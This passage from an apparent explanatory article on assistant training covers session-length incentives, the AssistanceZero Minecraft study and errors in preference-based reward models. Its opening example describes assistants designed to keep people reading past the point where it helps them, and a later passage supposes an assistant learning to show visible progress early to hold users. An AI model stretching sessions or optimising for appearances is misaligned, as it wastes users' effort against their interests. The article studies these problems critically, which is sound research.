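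Longer sessions can leave a person worse off. As a simplified example, suppose an assistant's first reply is worth 4 to a person, net of effort, and each later reply leaves them 1 worse off. After every reply, there is a chance p that impulse leads them to read another. If p = 0.5, they read two replies on average and gain 3. If p = 0.9, they read ten on average and lose 5. A company that rewards long sessions would favour the design with p = 0.9. Someone who foresaw that loss would never open the assistant, so their absence from the log would be a sign of the problem.

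Shirali's model of steering similarly separates impulse from deliberation. Kleinberg and colleagues' argument applies even if nobody steers and the company has good intentions, because usage data alone don't show which preferences they reflect.

### Planning while unsure what the person wants

A developer can also train an assistant through an assistance game, which gives it a reason to keep learning the person's goal while it helps. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a Minecraft task in which a person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier assistance games. Placing or removing a block correctly earns 1 point, and doing so incorrectly loses 1.

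The method extends AlphaZero, a system that learned to play chess and Go:

1. A neural network reads the history of the game and predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next.
2. A search procedure uses these predictions to simulate possible sequences of actions and estimate their rewards.
3. The assistant acts on the result of the search.
4. During training, the network learns from the search results, the rewards that followed, the true plan and the simulated person's actions.

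A standard reinforcement learning method without these predictions hardly helped. Most of its attempts to place a block early in training were wrong, so it learned to build little or nothing. A simulated person took about 200 actions alone, 191 with the best version of the standard method and 158 with AssistanceZero. The person and assistant also completed more of the house with AssistanceZero than with the standard method.

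The choice of simulated person mattered. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 building sessions and compared several models with real behaviour. The table shows how much of a house each completed alone.

| Builder | After 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Model that plans to maximise reward | 97% | 100% |
| Model that imitates people | 17% | 71% |
| Model that combines imitation and planning | 44% | 91% |
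| Real people | 42% | 95% |

The planning model was far too efficient and predicted individual actions poorly. The imitation model predicted actions well, but its small errors accumulated and slowed it down. The researchers used the combined model to train their final assistant.

They then asked real people to build the same house five times. After a practice round, each participant built it alone and with three assistants, in random order. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, AssistanceZero scored 3.1, an assistant trained to imitate a human expert scored 1.7, and the human expert scored 4.0. Participants also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when building alone. The participants were impressed that it learned from corrections. After someone removed one or two wrong blocks, it would remove others like them.

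This is good evidence that planning under uncertainty can work in a complex task. It doesn't show that the method is better than RLHF, because Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a full RLHF assistant for comparison. They explain that RLHF is hard to apply here, since a rater can't easily judge a move in isolation.

The simulated person also can't quit. They can only do nothing for a turn, move, place a block or break one. The reward doesn't subtract anything for their effort, so even a simulated person who plans ahead has no reason to give up. The study shows that the assistant reduces work for people who carry on, but not that it would keep a discouraged person from leaving. To test that, researchers could add an action that ends the session and a penalty for each of the person's actions. An assistant trained with such a person might learn to make visible progress early, before the person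 loses hope.

Laidlaw and colleagues outline a version for language models in which the exchange continues until the person ends it. One language model would play the person, and another would judge whether the task was complete. The simulated person could quit early, but the result would depend on whether it quit when a real person would, and Chen's comparison with real customers gives reason to doubt that. A judge that scores only completion would also give the same score after two questions as after twelve, unless the simulated person quit in between.

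### Can more feedback replace a model of the person?

The case for relying on large amounts of feedback is that hand-written models of people are often wrong, and a flexible network can learn patterns nobody thought to specify. In the Minecraft study, an imitation model that used earlier events predicted people's behavior better than one that used only the current situation, although the formal theory assumed that the current situation was enough. In the delivery game, the choice between regret and reward within the clip also mattered less as the number of preferences grew.

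The argument for an explicit model is that some errors remain no matter how much feedback is collected. Marklund and Van Roy give an example with two actions, worth 0 and 0.5. Suppose the worse action usually appears in clips whose ending the rater values at 1, and the better action in clips whose ending the rater values at −1. The clips are then worth 1 and −0.5 in total, so raters usually prefer the one with the worse action. A reward model that ignores the future will score the worse action higher, and more comparisons of the same kind will increase its confidence in that ranking.

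The delivery game doesn't contradict this. Knox and colleagues collected a second set of comparisons solely to help the model that considers only reward within the clip. Without them, that model had led to worse driving than choosing moves at random. Large-scale feedback can replace assumptions about people only when it includes the missing comparisons, such as exchanges that differ in length but produce the same letter, or ratings that people give after they have used the result. Records of people leaving without comment would not provide these, however many were collected.

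The standard reward model is a reasonable choice for single replies that raters read carefully, and modeling patience in detail would probably add little. For long exchanges that users can leave at any time, developers should explicitly model users' expected effort and departure. They can still learn much of that model from data, as Laidlaw and colleagues did when they combined imitation with planning.
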